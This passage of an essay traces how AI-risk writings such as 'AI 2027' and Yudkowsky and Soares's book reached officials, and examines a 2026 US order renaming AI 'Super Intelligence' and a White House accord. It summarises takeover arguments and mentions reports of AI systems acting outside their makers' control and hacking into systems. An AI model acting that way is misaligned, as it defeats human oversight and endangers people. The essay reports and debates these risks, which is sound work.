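"AI 2027" is a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published online in April 2025. In it, an American company uses AI to automate its own research and has superhuman systems by the end of 2027. In one of the two endings, AI kills everyone. In May 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he was worried about AI and had read the paper by an earlier guest on Douthat's podcast, meaning Kokotajlo. Vance is the most senior known reader of "AI 2027", but a search for the title would miss his remark because he gave neither the title nor Kokotajlo's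 name.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it reached the *New York Times* best-seller list. They argue that developers train AI models rather than writing them line by line, and so can't choose what goals a model ends up with or simply correct a bad one. In their view, a superintelligent system would almost certainly have different goals from people, would need the resources that people depend on, and would win any conflict. They consider this outcome nearly certain, whereas Bostrom described a similar one as what might happen by default. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Sam Altman in 2023, thought things were worrying but "not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest".

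Official use of this book is harder to show. Baroness Foster told the Lords that modern AI systems are "grown" and that not even their developers understand them, and one of the book's chapters is called "Grown, Not Crafted". However, she named no source, and researchers at AI companies had been using the same comparison for some time. Like the King Midas comparison, it is weak evidence that a speaker drew on a particular text.

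In October 2025, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published another open letter, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement cites no sources, so it could not lead to a dispute over citations like the one about the pause letter's first note.

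### Where the authors went

The Future of Life Institute's demand had grown from a six-month pause to an open-ended prohibition. Russell, who signed both letters, described the second as a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

In a podcast interview in late 2023, Bostrom worried that alarm about AI could become "like a big wrecking ball" and start a social stampede. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* quotes him as saying, "It would be tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence". He thought a permanent halt was still unlikely, but more likely than it had ever been.

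The Daily Beast wrongly called this an about-face. Its own article reports that he still considered concern about AI slightly too low. In 2003 he had wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and by his own definition, never building it could count as an existential catastrophe. The change was that by late 2023 he could imagine the public going further than he wanted.

Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. According to the institute's own account, the philosophy faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, well before the row over his old email, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom left the university, so reporters covering extinction risk could no longer quote him as an Oxford professor with an institute. His next book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), is about what people would do with their lives if advanced technology had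 solved their practical problems.

### A critic of speculation about AI

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) criticises Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Russell's *Human Compatible* and Tegmark's *Life 3.0* as examples of speculative talk about AI that he considers vague, close to science fiction and useful to the technology industry. He argues that Bostrom treats superintelligence as obviously plausible without explaining how it would arise, and has no grounds for thinking that software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. Grba also argues that Russell assumes human interests don't conflict and overlooks the flawed systems to which people are already handing over decisions, and that Tegmark touches on ethics but avoids present inequalities of power.

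The objection about domination misreads Bostrom, who treats control over people as a means and not as the machine's final goal. Russell discusses people's conflicting preferences at length in *Human Compatible*, though his solutions are open to doubt. Grba's objection about how superintelligence would arise is stronger. Bostrom describes several routes to it but couldn't show that any would work, and Grba is right that nobody has settled whether a computer can reproduce human intelligence. Still, a machine might outperform people at planning and research without thinking as they do.

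Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, gave a more practical answer in the speech that prompted the Lords debate. He acknowledged the risk of "hype and scaremongering" and said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. He added that although AI "may never 'mean' us harm", it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. An organisation can prepare for a danger without claiming that it is likely. But the same is true of many dangers, and McCallum didn't give even the rough odds that a security service needs to decide how much to spend on each.

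Grba's complaint about vagueness applies with much more force to what the American government did with the word.

### "Super is the best word of all"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order in full. Trump's stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term came into use. The newspaper describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's reputation at a time when 71% of people in one poll wanted stricter safeguards.

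The order gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in American law. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set, including the COMPAS program described in *The Alignment Problem* and software that suggests films. Under this definition, the ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence would cover all of these systems.

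| Text | What the word covers |
|---|---|
| Bostrom | a machine intellect that greatly exceeds people in practically every field |
| Lords Library briefing for January 2026 | a hypothetical AI that could outcompete people at all cognitive tasks |
| Trump's order | everything American law already calls artificial intelligence |
| White House Accord | in practice, the most advanced models of 2026 |

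The order doesn't mention any author or book. It credits American scientists with naming artificial intelligence seventy years ago, but it doesn't credit anyone with the new term. Amar Ujala's *एआई की जगह ‘सुपर इंटेलिजेंस’*, a Hindi report, says that Trump chose the name after a social media poll in which the other options included "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. He explained that "super is the best word of all and it's the simplest". He probably didn't take the term from Bostrom, since he considered "extreme" as a substitute.

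Even so, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) calls the word he used an existing term of art, and he could have heard it from the industry. Ilya Sutskever had founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta had named its AI division Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Bostrom's book helped make the word familiar to the people who chose those names, so his use of it may trace back to the book through several steps, but no document records them.

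Academics objected to the new usage. Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics in Melbourne, thought it exaggerated what current AI can do. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called it "just marketing", as The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* reports.

On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes its main commitments. Companies promise to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models, and to make sure the models don't hack or get into computer systems in unintended ways. They also promise internal checks, outside auditors and a committee of independent directors. The meeting followed a series of revelations about AI systems acting outside their makers' control, which the promise about hacking seems to address.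 "Alignment" needed no explanation by then, although it could still mean anything from giving polite answers to ensuring human survival. The companies later told the White House that they would have the auditors in place by the end of 2026 and the committees meeting by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

In the same month the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported, but China's own statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists among its members Vance, who had read a text about superintelligence in the older sense.

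A month after the order, immigration officials were asking suppliers for "SI-powered" surveillance technology, but Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, and researchers at national laboratories still said "AI" by mistake. Trump wrote in October that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY". In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, would soon make the new term mandatory. A binding rule could be challenged on free speech grounds under the First Amendment, according to the Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

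The meaning may change again. Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition that reflects the technology's new capabilities, but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the White House does not have to publish the proposal and that only Congress can change the law. The press seems not to have reported a definition by early December. Until there is one, "Super Intelligence" in an American government document shows only that its author followed the order, and a search for the word will find thousands of pages that have nothing to do with Bostrom.

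The older meaning of "superintelligence" still appears in commentary. In Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), Jason Blazakis defines it as machines that outthink "the best human minds in nearly every field". In 2003, Bostrom wrote about an intellect that vastly outperforms "the best human brains in practically every field". Blazakis names Yudkowsky, Soares, Hinton and Bengio, but not Bostrom, as people who have warned about superintelligence.
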